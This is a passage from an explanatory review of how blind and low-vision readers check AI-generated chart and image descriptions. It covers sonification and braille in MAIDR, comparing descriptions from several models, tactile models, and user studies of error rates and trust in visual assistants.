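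## Checking a description without sight: MAIDR with AI, and comparing several descriptions

BLV readers can check a description by going back to the data in another form, such as sound or braille, or by collecting several descriptions and looking for differences. Researchers have tried both methods with BLV readers. Neither requires sight, unlike redrawing the chart from its description and comparing the two pictures. Either method can expose a wrong number, but both can easily miss a truncated axis or a data gap.

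### A chart in four forms

*MAIDR* (Seo, Xia and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that lets blind readers explore a chart in a web browser. It needs an image of the chart and a data file with the chart type, the title, the axis labels and every value. Readers move from value to value with the arrow keys and turn each of four forms of output on or off with a single key.

| Form | What the reader gets |
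|---|---|
| Text | The screen reader speaks the label and value at the current position. |
| Sound | The chart plays as a sonification, with tones that move from one ear to the other along the horizontal axis. |
| Braille | A row of dot patterns shows the shape of the chart. |
| Review | The current value appears in ordinary braille and stays there until the reader moves on. |

A braille display has a row of cells whose pins rise and fall to form characters. MAIDR uses the height of the raised pins within each cell to show a value. Raised pins at the bottom of the cell mean the value is in the lowest quarter, and raised pins at the top mean it is in the highest.

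Seo and colleagues deliberately left a ready-made summary out of the text form so that readers could draw their own conclusions. MAIDR is useful for checking a description because no language model produces its tones, dots or numbers. If a description swaps two digits and gives home sales in 2016 as 13,603, the reader can move to the 2016 bar and hear 16,303.

Eleven blind people used MAIDR to answer questions about a bar chart, a heat map (a grid in which colors stand for values), a box plot and a scatter plot. Most started with sound or braille to get the overall shape, then turned to text for details. The researchers conclude that MAIDR helped participants interpret the charts accurately. Participants did tasks such as finding the highest bar, comparing values and judging a shape, but were not asked to find missing data or work out where an axis starts.

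### Home sales and library visits in braille

The braille form can give very different impressions of the same data, depending on how a program calculates the four heights. It could measure each value as a share of the highest one, or by its position between the lowest and the highest. The table shows what a reader would feel for the two example charts with each method, if the program left a blank cell for each year without a count.

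| How the program sets the heights | Home sales, 2015 and 2016 | Library visits, 2016 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| As a share of the highest value | Top, top | Top, top, blank, blank, blank, top, top |
| By position between lowest and highest | Bottom, top | Bottom, bottom, blank, blank, blank, top, top |

With the first method, the two home-sales bars feel equally tall, which is a fair impression of a 5% rise. With the second, one bar is at the bottom and the other at the top, so the braille exaggerates the rise even more than the published chart does. It would exaggerate the rise even if the published axis started at zero. Sound has the same problem if the lowest value always gets the lowest tone and the highest value the highest tone, because two rising bars then produce the same pair of tones whether sales grew by 5% or 500%.

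A reader can't learn from either method that the published axis starts at 15,000. The data file contains the values and the axis labels, but the paper doesn't list the start of the axis among the file's contents. A reader can listen to the two figures in MAIDR and divide one by the other to find out that a description exaggerates, but can't find out this way that the chart exaggerates.

The check works better for the library chart. A reader who feels two characters, three blanks and two more characters has good reason to question the claim that visits rose steadily from 2016 to 2022. But the blanks appear only if the data file has an entry for each missing year and the program leaves a blank cell for an empty entry. MAIDR does this for heat maps, but the paper doesn't describe a similar rule for bar charts.

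If the file contains only the four counts, the four braille characters sit side by side and the four tones play without a pause. The reader could still notice in the text form that the year jumps from 2017 to 2021. Someone who used only sound or braille would perceive an unbroken rise, as would a sighted person looking at the line.

### Checking answers about box plots

In *MAIDR Meets AI*, Seo, Kamath and colleagues (2024) added a language model to MAIDR. Readers can ask questions about a chart and compare several AI answers side by side. Eight blind or low-vision people tried it with box plots. In a box plot, a box covers the middle half of the values, a line across it marks the median, and lines called whiskers extend toward the extremes. Unusual values, or outliers, appear separately.

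According to the accessibility site A11y Paradise's summary of the study, participants knew the model might invent things and developed three ways of checking its answers. They compared an answer with what they heard in the sonification, compared answers with one another, and asked the same question in different words.

Only the first of these checks compares the description with the data. Suppose an AI description includes the claim that the values in the box are spread evenly around the median. In MAIDR's braille form, the number of characters in each part of a box plot shows how wide that part is. A reader who feels two characters on one side of the median and six on the other knows that the claim is wrong, even if it appears in every AI answer.

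Participants with stronger data literacy asked more targeted questions and were better at detecting the model's errors. To check a claim about a median, for example, a reader has to know what a median is and where to find it. The summary doesn't include counts of the errors participants caught or missed, so the size of this advantage is unclear.

Some participants found comparing several answers demanding. Many wanted the model to point out notable patterns and anomalies without being asked, since they otherwise had to ask about every aspect of the data.

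### Nine descriptions of one image

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, developed a check that works when the reader has only an image. Many blind people already run the same picture through several apps and compare the results. The researchers' system automates this:

1. Three vision-language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) each describe the image three times.
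2. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits the nine descriptions into single claims and groups the ones about the same thing.
3. It writes a combined description that joins conflicting claims with "or" and counts the support for each. For the home-sales chart, the text might give sales in 2016 as 16,300 (3 of 3 GPT, 3 of 3 Gemini) or 16,800 (3 of 3 Claude).
4. It then writes a shorter summary with three lists, for agreements, disagreements and details that only some models mention.

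Fifteen BLV people who regularly used AI image descriptions tested the system on nine images chosen for their difficulty. Three of the images showed data: a map of how many Americans have ancestors from each European country, a stacked bar chart of references to alcohol on Taylor Swift's albums, and a photo of a graph on a screen. The others included a medicine bottle, a washing machine panel and an outfit.

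Each participant got a single description for three of the images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the combined description with its summary for the rest. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything that seemed incorrect, speculative or a matter of opinion. The counts in the table are totals for 45 viewings per condition.

| | One description | List of nine | Combined text and summary |
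|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Incorrect claims rightly flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims rightly flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Claims wrongly flagged | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Average reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With the combined text and summary, participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims as with one description. With the plain list, they flagged 4.2 times as many, so most of the gain came from having several descriptions. The combined version produced fewer false alarms. Excluding matters of opinion and irrelevant remarks, 13 of the 104 flags participants raised with it were wrong, compared with 17 of 86 with the list.

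Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and so more errors to find. A participant may have flagged a mistake by Claude that the single description didn't contain. The 4.9 therefore doesn't mean that readers became 4.9 times better at finding the errors in a given description. Chen and colleagues counted what participants flagged, not what they missed, so the study can't show what share of the errors they found.

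The drop in perceived reliability was reasonable for these images. One participant considered the single description of the Taylor Swift chart very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although this image was among those with the most factual errors. But the study included no easy images, so it doesn't show whether the system would also make readers doubt accurate descriptions.

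### When every description leaves out the same thing

A comparison can only reveal differences. Suppose all nine descriptions of the home-sales chart give the two correct figures, say that sales rose, and don't mention the axis. The summary lists the figures under agreements and nothing under disagreements. The reader can't tell from it that anything is missing, and has more reason than before to feel well informed. One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about points on which the models agreed.

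For the library chart, agreement among the descriptions could make a false number more convincing. If a reader asks for the figure in each year, all nine descriptions may give 58,000 for 2019 because every model reads the same line, even though nobody made a count that year. Even if the answers ranged from 57,500 to 58,500, the reader would probably conclude that the models had measured the line imprecisely and not realize that there was no count for 2019.

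More descriptions do improve the odds that one of them mentions the axis. If each description mentions it with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* descriptions does so is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If *q* is 10%, nine descriptions raise the chance from 10% to 61%. If *q* is 2%, they raise the chance only to 17%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because three descriptions by the same model tend to leave out the same things.

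The reader then has to believe the one description that mentions the axis. Participants in the study often doubted claims that appeared only once or twice. One flagged a correct figure for Romania on the ancestry map because it appeared in only some of the models' descriptions. Another noticed that only one description covered a chart's axes and commented, "It is what I need, but I'm not sure if it is correct." Readers could also doubt a correct warning that the home-sales axis starts at 15,000.

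Having several descriptions also changed what participants flagged. With one description, they mostly flagged missing details (13 of 24 flags). One participant, who knew that an image showed a graph, asked why the description gave no information about the horizontal axis. Inconsistencies accounted for 97 of 101 flags with the list and 112 of 118 with the combined version. Nine descriptions together leave out less than a single description does, which may explain part of the change. But readers looking for conflicts may also pay less attention to details missing from every description.

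When models disagree about a misleading chart, the majority can be wrong. In the tests by Mahbub and colleagues, inverted axes badly misled GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 but had little effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Comparing the three might usefully show a reader that they disagree about whether a value rose or fell, but a reader who went with the majority would get the trend backwards.

A developer could reveal such omissions by having the system ask every model where the value axis starts and whether any years are missing, then compare the answers. But for the library chart, all nine answers could be that no years are missing.

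### Learning a chart type by touch

The participant who noticed the missing horizontal axis could object because she knew that graphs have one. *Touching or Chatting*, a July 2026 study by He, McCracken and colleagues, tested whether a tactile model gives readers this kind of knowledge about less familiar charts, and whether it helps them get more from an AI assistant.

The researchers chose two chart types that are common in science. A violin plot shows the distribution of values as a shape that is widest where most values lie. A clustered heat map groups similar rows of colored cells and shows the groups with branching lines, called a dendrogram. Each of the 12 BLV participants learned one chart type with a 3D-printed model, written instructions and an assistant based on GPT-5.2, and the other with only the instructions and the assistant. For each type, they then explored a new, more complex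 dataset with the assistant and a short alt text, but no tactile version of the chart.

| Participants' answers | With tactile model | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Chart type: correct | 30.0% | 31.7% |
| Chart type: wrong | 33.3% | 23.3% |
| New dataset: correct | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| New dataset: good factual observations | 50.0% | 44.4% |

The remaining answers were partly correct or "OK". The tactile model didn't improve understanding of either the chart types or the new datasets. Factual observations were slightly better with it, but there were so few participants that the difference was only about two answers. He and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small to show an effect, and that the learning phase, which averaged 18 minutes, may have been too short.

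Participants' opinions of the tactile models were much more positive than these results. Eleven of the 12 preferred to have the tactile model, and the other said it depended on how complex the chart type was. Several said touch helped them decide what to ask. One participant had learned the heat map by touch and the violin plot from text. She asked about extremes, averages and ranges in the heat map, but her questions about the violin plot were all either broad or impossible to answer from the dataset.

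Another participant asked the assistant detailed questions about what he felt on the tactile heat map. He noticed that some of the dendrogram's lines didn't join a row directly and asked whether this was normal. He then asked why one actor's line extended so far before it met the others. The assistant's answers were too technical to clear up his confusion, but an interviewer cleared it up by explaining that the lines join groups step by step. Touching the chart let him ask about specific details that a reader with only a description might never have noticed.

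The assistant by itself gave less help to people who didn't know where to begin. Four participants asked it nothing while learning either chart type. One who found the violin plot difficult said she had no questions "because I don't know what to ask it".

The reported results therefore show only that readers say they ask better questions after learning a chart type by touch, not whether they would catch a wrong answer. A tactile model of a bar chart with bars that start at zero might teach readers to ask where the axis starts on other bar charts, but nobody in this study learned about bar charts.

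A tactile copy of the published chart would reveal more, because it preserves the drawing. On a copy of the home-sales chart, the second bar would feel more than twice as tall as the first, and the reader could find the label 15,000 at the bottom of the axis. Sound and braille made from the values don't convey this exaggeration or the reason for it. A copy of the library chart wouldn't help, because the line would feel as unbroken as it looks.

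### The cost of checking

All of these checks take equipment, practice or time. MAIDR's sound and text forms work with an ordinary screen reader, but its braille forms require a braille display. Of the 176 people who filled in the sign-up form for the first MAIDR study, the researchers contacted only 18, having excluded people who had no braille display, knew fewer than three of the four chart types, or didn't understand ideas such as correlation. Sessions for the 11 who took part lasted two and a half to three hours, including training. The results may therefore not apply to readers with less knowledge of charts, who probably need the most help with checking.

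Readers also differ in which forms they can use. One participant with high-frequency hearing loss could hear the tones but learned little from them, while another, who works in computer music, was used to hearing very small differences in pitch. Tactile models have to be printed for each chart. He et al. mailed theirs to participants, one of whom expected it would be a while before blind people could print charts on demand.

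Comparing descriptions requires no special equipment, but it takes a lot of reading. Thirteen of the 15 participants found the list of nine descriptions too much to process because they had to remember each one while listening to the next. The summary is quicker, and 11 participants liked it best. But participants considered comparisons most useful for high-stakes or subjective questions, so a reader who hears "Home sales rose from 15,509 to 16,303" may see no reason to compare descriptions.

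The biggest obstacle to using sound or braille as a check is that a chart found online as an image has no data file. A vision-language model could create one by reading the values off the picture, but then the check would not be independent. For the library chart, the model might misread the 2019 value as 58,000 visitors. The tone for that year would fit between the tones on either side and seem to confirm a description based on the same misreading.

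Of these checks, only comparing descriptions works directly on such an image, but the reader still has to rely on AI, because every description comes from a model. Publishers could offer an independent check by supplying the data file with the chart. To cover both example charts, the file would need to include the axis's starting value and an empty entry for each year without a count.

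## General assistants in daily use: errors, trust and checking among blind users

A BLV reader who finds a chart on a news site probably won't have a data file for MAIDR or want to read nine descriptions, and is more likely to ask a general assistant. In *Everyday Uncertainty*, Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025) name several that blind people use, including Microsoft's Seeing AI, Be My AI, Aira Access AI, and Picture Smart AI, which is part of the JAWS screen reader. People also use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

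Studies of how blind people use general AI assistants have mostly involved photos of objects, labels and rooms, so their error rates don't show how often descriptions of charts are wrong. Their findings about trust and checking are more likely to apply to charts.

### Two weeks of questions to GPT-4o

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) is a two-week diary study of 20 people, 13 blind and seven with low vision, conducted in late 2024. They used VisionPal, an app the researchers modeled on Seeing AI. The user takes a photo, GPT-4o describes it in one sentence, and the user can then ask questions in a chat and rate the result. Participants made 551 entries and asked 626 questions.

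Three researchers graded the output against the photos. A description got 3 points if it contained no false details, 2 if it contained one, and 1 if it contained more. About 92% of the descriptions got 3 points. The researchers then set aside 77 questions that couldn't be answered from the photo and graded the answers to the other 549.

| Result | All questions (549) | Questions about text or graphics (156) |
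|---|---|---|
| Correct, or true but incomplete | 346 (63.0%) | 64 (41.0%) |
| Partly or completely false | 122 (22.2%) | 54 (34.6%) |
| App declined to answer | 59 (10.8%) | 28 (17.9%) |
| Ignored question or technical failure | 22 (4.0%) | 10 (6.4%) |

The percentages include questions that got no answer. Of the 468 answers the app gave, 26% contained something false, as did 46% of those about text and graphics. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as a wrong cooking time or a mix-up between 100 mg and 200 mg in a medication dose. The app mostly declined to read text it treated as sensitive, but not consistently. It read one participant a letter about his salary but refused to read another's mail.

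The published findings don't discuss any specific entry about a chart. The closest category is text and graphics, because reading a chart also involves reading small printed numbers. But a screenshot of a chart is usually sharper than a phone photo of a pill bottle, and newer models read charts better than GPT-4o did, so the error rate for a chart today could be much lower than 46%.

The grading also misses most omissions, because the researchers deducted points from descriptions only for false details. They did label 35 answers "true but incomplete", but they judged completeness by what the question asked.

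If a participant had asked for the library's 2019 figure, a grader who noticed the gap would have set the question aside as unanswerable. The paper has no statistics on how the app handled such questions, though it mentions that the app gave confident-sounding answers about text it couldn't read.

### High ratings and unnoticed errors

On average, participants rated their satisfaction at 4.13 out of 5 and their trust at 3.76, where 3 meant "somewhat trustworthy" and 4 meant "trustworthy". They rated trust below 3 in 26 of the 446 completed entries.

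Low ratings often came from people who had discovered an error. One participant asked whether some cheese had blue mold on it. The app answered no, but a friend nearby could see the mold. Without the friend, the participant might have trusted the answer. Another participant got a wrong airplane seat number, which caused confusion during boarding. A false belief about a chart, such as thinking that library visits rose every year, rarely has such immediate consequences.

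Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues break the ratings down by goal and location but not by whether the answers were right, so we don't know how many false answers people trusted. One participant gradually stopped comparing the app's answers with other sources because the answers kept turning out to be accurate. Trust built this way takes into account only the errors that a user eventually discovers.

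Length can also make an answer more convincing. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an early report on the diary study, cites an experiment in which 20 BLV people rated answers to questions about photos. The participants tended to find long answers plausible whether or not the answers were correct.

*A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* warns that errors are causing a "crisis of trust" that could keep people from adopting AI descriptions. The diary study suggests that too much trust is at least as serious a problem, because people gave high ratings to an app that was often wrong.

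### Answering without enough information

An assistant could help by declining to answer when an image doesn't contain the information. Anders Søgaard's group at the University of Copenhagen and colleagues at Heriot-Watt University tested this in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025).

In an initial survey of 106 people with visual impairments, 87% used AI for visual assistance or would consider it. Some mentioned diagrams in chemistry and math, the closest any reported answer came to charts. Respondents often said they struggled to check whether the AI's information was correct.

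The researchers then tested 12 openly available models on five kinds of task. In one task, seven models answered questions about 98 videos recorded by blind and low-vision people. Some questions were about visible objects, while others were about something the video didn't show. A model that was asked what was written on a parcel answered "Amazon", when it should have declined because the video didn't contain enough information to tell.

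The models scored 56% to 78% on questions about visible features such as color, but only 8% to 18% on the unanswerable ones. Telling them to express uncertainty when necessary improved some only a little and led others to express uncertainty about questions they could have answered.

Søgaard goes further in an April 2026 news article, *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026), saying that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". The paper's reported results support a narrower claim, that models answer when they should decline. They don't include any measure of how confident the answers sounded.

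These models are also old now. The best newer models handled most unanswerable chart questions well in tests by Oamen and colleagues, though blurred labels still caused trouble.

### Everyday checks, applied to charts

Two interview studies describe how blind people check assistants' output. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people in the US in autumn 2023 for *Misfitting With AI*. All used Seeing AI, and seven used Be My AI, which was new at the time. Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed 19 people in early 2024 for *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, asking about Be My AI and chatbots such as ChatGPT.

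Some blind users check an answer against what they already know. One participant tried Be My AI in a familiar bar and noticed that it listed brands the bar didn't sell. Others automatically corrected small reading errors, such as a web address ending in "dot corn". This kind of check can catch implausible errors in a chart description, but the invented figure of 58,000 library visitors in 2019 is plausible because it falls between the real counts for 2017 and 2021.

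Participants also advised beginners to try an assistant first on tasks where mistakes do no harm. A blind or low-vision reader could do this with a few charts whose axes and missing years they already know from a data file or a sighted friend. They would learn whether the assistant tends to mention these details, though not whether it will for the next chart.

**Touch and sound.** An app identified one participant's package as possibly ice pops, but the participant could feel it was corn on the cob. Another participant could tell cans of food apart by shaking them. A blind reader can't check a chart on a phone this way, because the screen feels the same whatever it shows. They would need a tactile copy, or sound or braille made from the data.

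When accuracy was important, participants asked a sighted person they trusted, and otherwise they asked whoever was around. One teacher doubted Be My AI's claim that the staff room had a vending machine, but a colleague confirmed that it did. What a colleague reports about a chart depends on the question. A colleague asked whether home sales rose will say yes, but the user may have to ask where the axis starts to learn that it starts at 15,000. In the library chart, the colleague may see only an unbroken line.

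Some blind users check an answer by repeating the question or trying another app. When one app called an object a clock and another called it a hat, the participant knew that something was wrong but not which app to believe. A participant in *Say It My Way* would ask about a color "a couple of times" to see whether the answer changed. As with the nine descriptions in the previous section, comparing answers can expose a misread value but not an omission that all the answers share.

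Some participants looked for evidence outside the app. After Be My AI read out the extension number of one participant's office phone, the participant called it and reached someone else. Another looked up unfamiliar brands online. Looking outside the app is probably the best everyday check for a chart, too. The reader can ask the assistant which source the chart names, find the original figures and compare them with the description. A table of library visits might show blanks for 2018 to 2020, though a table of home sales wouldn't show where the chart's axis starts. The check fails if the chart names no source or the assistant misreads it, as both models did with the theft chart's "EPF".

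Adnin and Das gave their participants a photo of a man with a dog. Be My AI described the dog as a guide dog and apparently a Rottweiler, though the photo showed no harness or other sign of a guide dog. In *From Practice to Perception*, a set of slides about the study, Das describes how one participant challenged the app. When the participant asked whether it was sure the dog was a Rottweiler, the app repeated its claim, but when asked to prove that the dog was a guide dog, it replied that it wasn't sure.

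Asking for evidence seems more useful than asking "Are you sure?" For the home-sales chart, the reader could ask for the lowest number printed on the vertical axis. For the library chart, they could ask what in the image shows that someone counted visitors in 2019. But a reader would think to ask these questions only if they already suspected a problem with the axis or the missing years. The model may also repeat an error when questioned. When one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants asked whether a "hiking pole" in a photo was really a white cane, Be My AI still called it a hiking pole.

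Before any of these checks, the assistant needs the whole chart. Participants often couldn't tell what their camera had captured. A photo of a printed chart might cut off the bottom of the axis, and then the user couldn't learn its starting value by asking the assistant. A screenshot is safer if the whole chart is on the screen.

### When people decide to check

Most participants in Adnin and Das's study didn't check every answer. According to Das, people trusted the tools "99%" or even "99.999%" of the time. They checked when an answer concerned health, money or work, or when it "seems fishy". Checking selectively saves effort, but a wrong chart description such as "Visits rose steadily from 52,000 to 63,000" can sound plausible, so it may go unchecked.

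Users' beliefs about the technology also affect how much they trust it. One participant thought ChatGPT searched a huge store of knowledge, called it "the king of knowledge", and assumed that any information it couldn't provide didn't exist. Someone who thinks this way may assume that a chart has no missing years if the description doesn't mention any. Other participants, who had programming experience or worked in technology, described ChatGPT as a machine that strings likely words together, which is closer to the truth and gives more reason to doubt its answers.

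Users also tended to blame themselves for errors. One said, "I gave it a bad prompt," and another thought Be My AI had confused a man's left and right hands because the photo hadn't uploaded correctly. Either belief could lead someone to retake a picture or reword a question when the model is at fault.

The 20 blind people Tang and colleagues interviewed in 2024 were more skeptical. They treated all information as tentative, whether it came from AI or from a person, and updated their understanding as they learned more. This attitude should keep a reader from basing an important decision on one chart description, though the reader still won't know what the description left out.

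In an interview, one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants complained that Seeing AI read the questions on a form without mentioning the checkboxes or the blank spaces for answers. As in the library chart, the important information was that something was empty, but people expect blanks on a form.

The same study includes complaints about how Seeing AI read tables. It mixed up a class schedule, and on a brownie box it alternated between lines of the recipe and the nutrition facts. The researchers think it read straight across the columns. A reader who photographs a printed data table to check a chart could have the same problem, although newer assistants may handle tables better.

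### What users gain, and what assistants could tell them

People have good reasons to use these assistants despite the errors. An earlier diary study by some of the same researchers used an older captioning model. Only 32% of its descriptions matched what a person might have said, and users rated their satisfaction at 2.76 out of 5. VisionPal let a Paralympic athlete check on her guide dog while running on a treadmill, and let an artist ask how his clay sculptures looked to a sighted person. One participant said help with the unlabeled buttons above an airplane seat could be "life-changing", even though the answer was wrong in that case.

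Some users prefer AI to help from people. One of Adnin and Das's participants had grown used to Be My AI because "some people just don't know how to describe things". Another had struggled for years to find anyone patient enough to teach them programming, and had learned more from ChatGPT in a year than in the previous 20.

Without an AI-generated description, blind readers often have no access to a chart at all. AFB acknowledges that a vague description is better than silence for someone browsing a website, but considers "better than nothing" a dangerously low standard. Both points apply to the home sales chart. A reader learns far more from the two correct figures than from the word "graphic", but can't tell from them whether the chart is fairly drawn.

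Confidence ratings could help readers judge an assistant's answer, but commercial visual assistance apps didn't offer them when Alharbi and colleagues published their study in 2024. The study's participants disagreed about whether they wanted the ratings. One thought a rating of 80% would be a useful sign that they should find a human reader. Another objected that an app can't calculate its accuracy without the original document to compare against.

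Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues propose nine behaviors for visual assistants, several of which would help with charts. An assistant that uses neutral language wouldn't say sales "shot up", and one that expresses uncertainty might say it can't tell whether the line shows annual counts. The researchers also want assistants to hand a task over to a better source when they lack the knowledge, which for a chart could mean telling the reader to look for the original data.

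Another of the nine behaviors could make omissions more likely. The researchers recommend that an assistant find out the user's goal and give only the information relevant to it. Someone who wants to know how home sales changed needs the two figures, so the assistant could reasonably leave out the axis.
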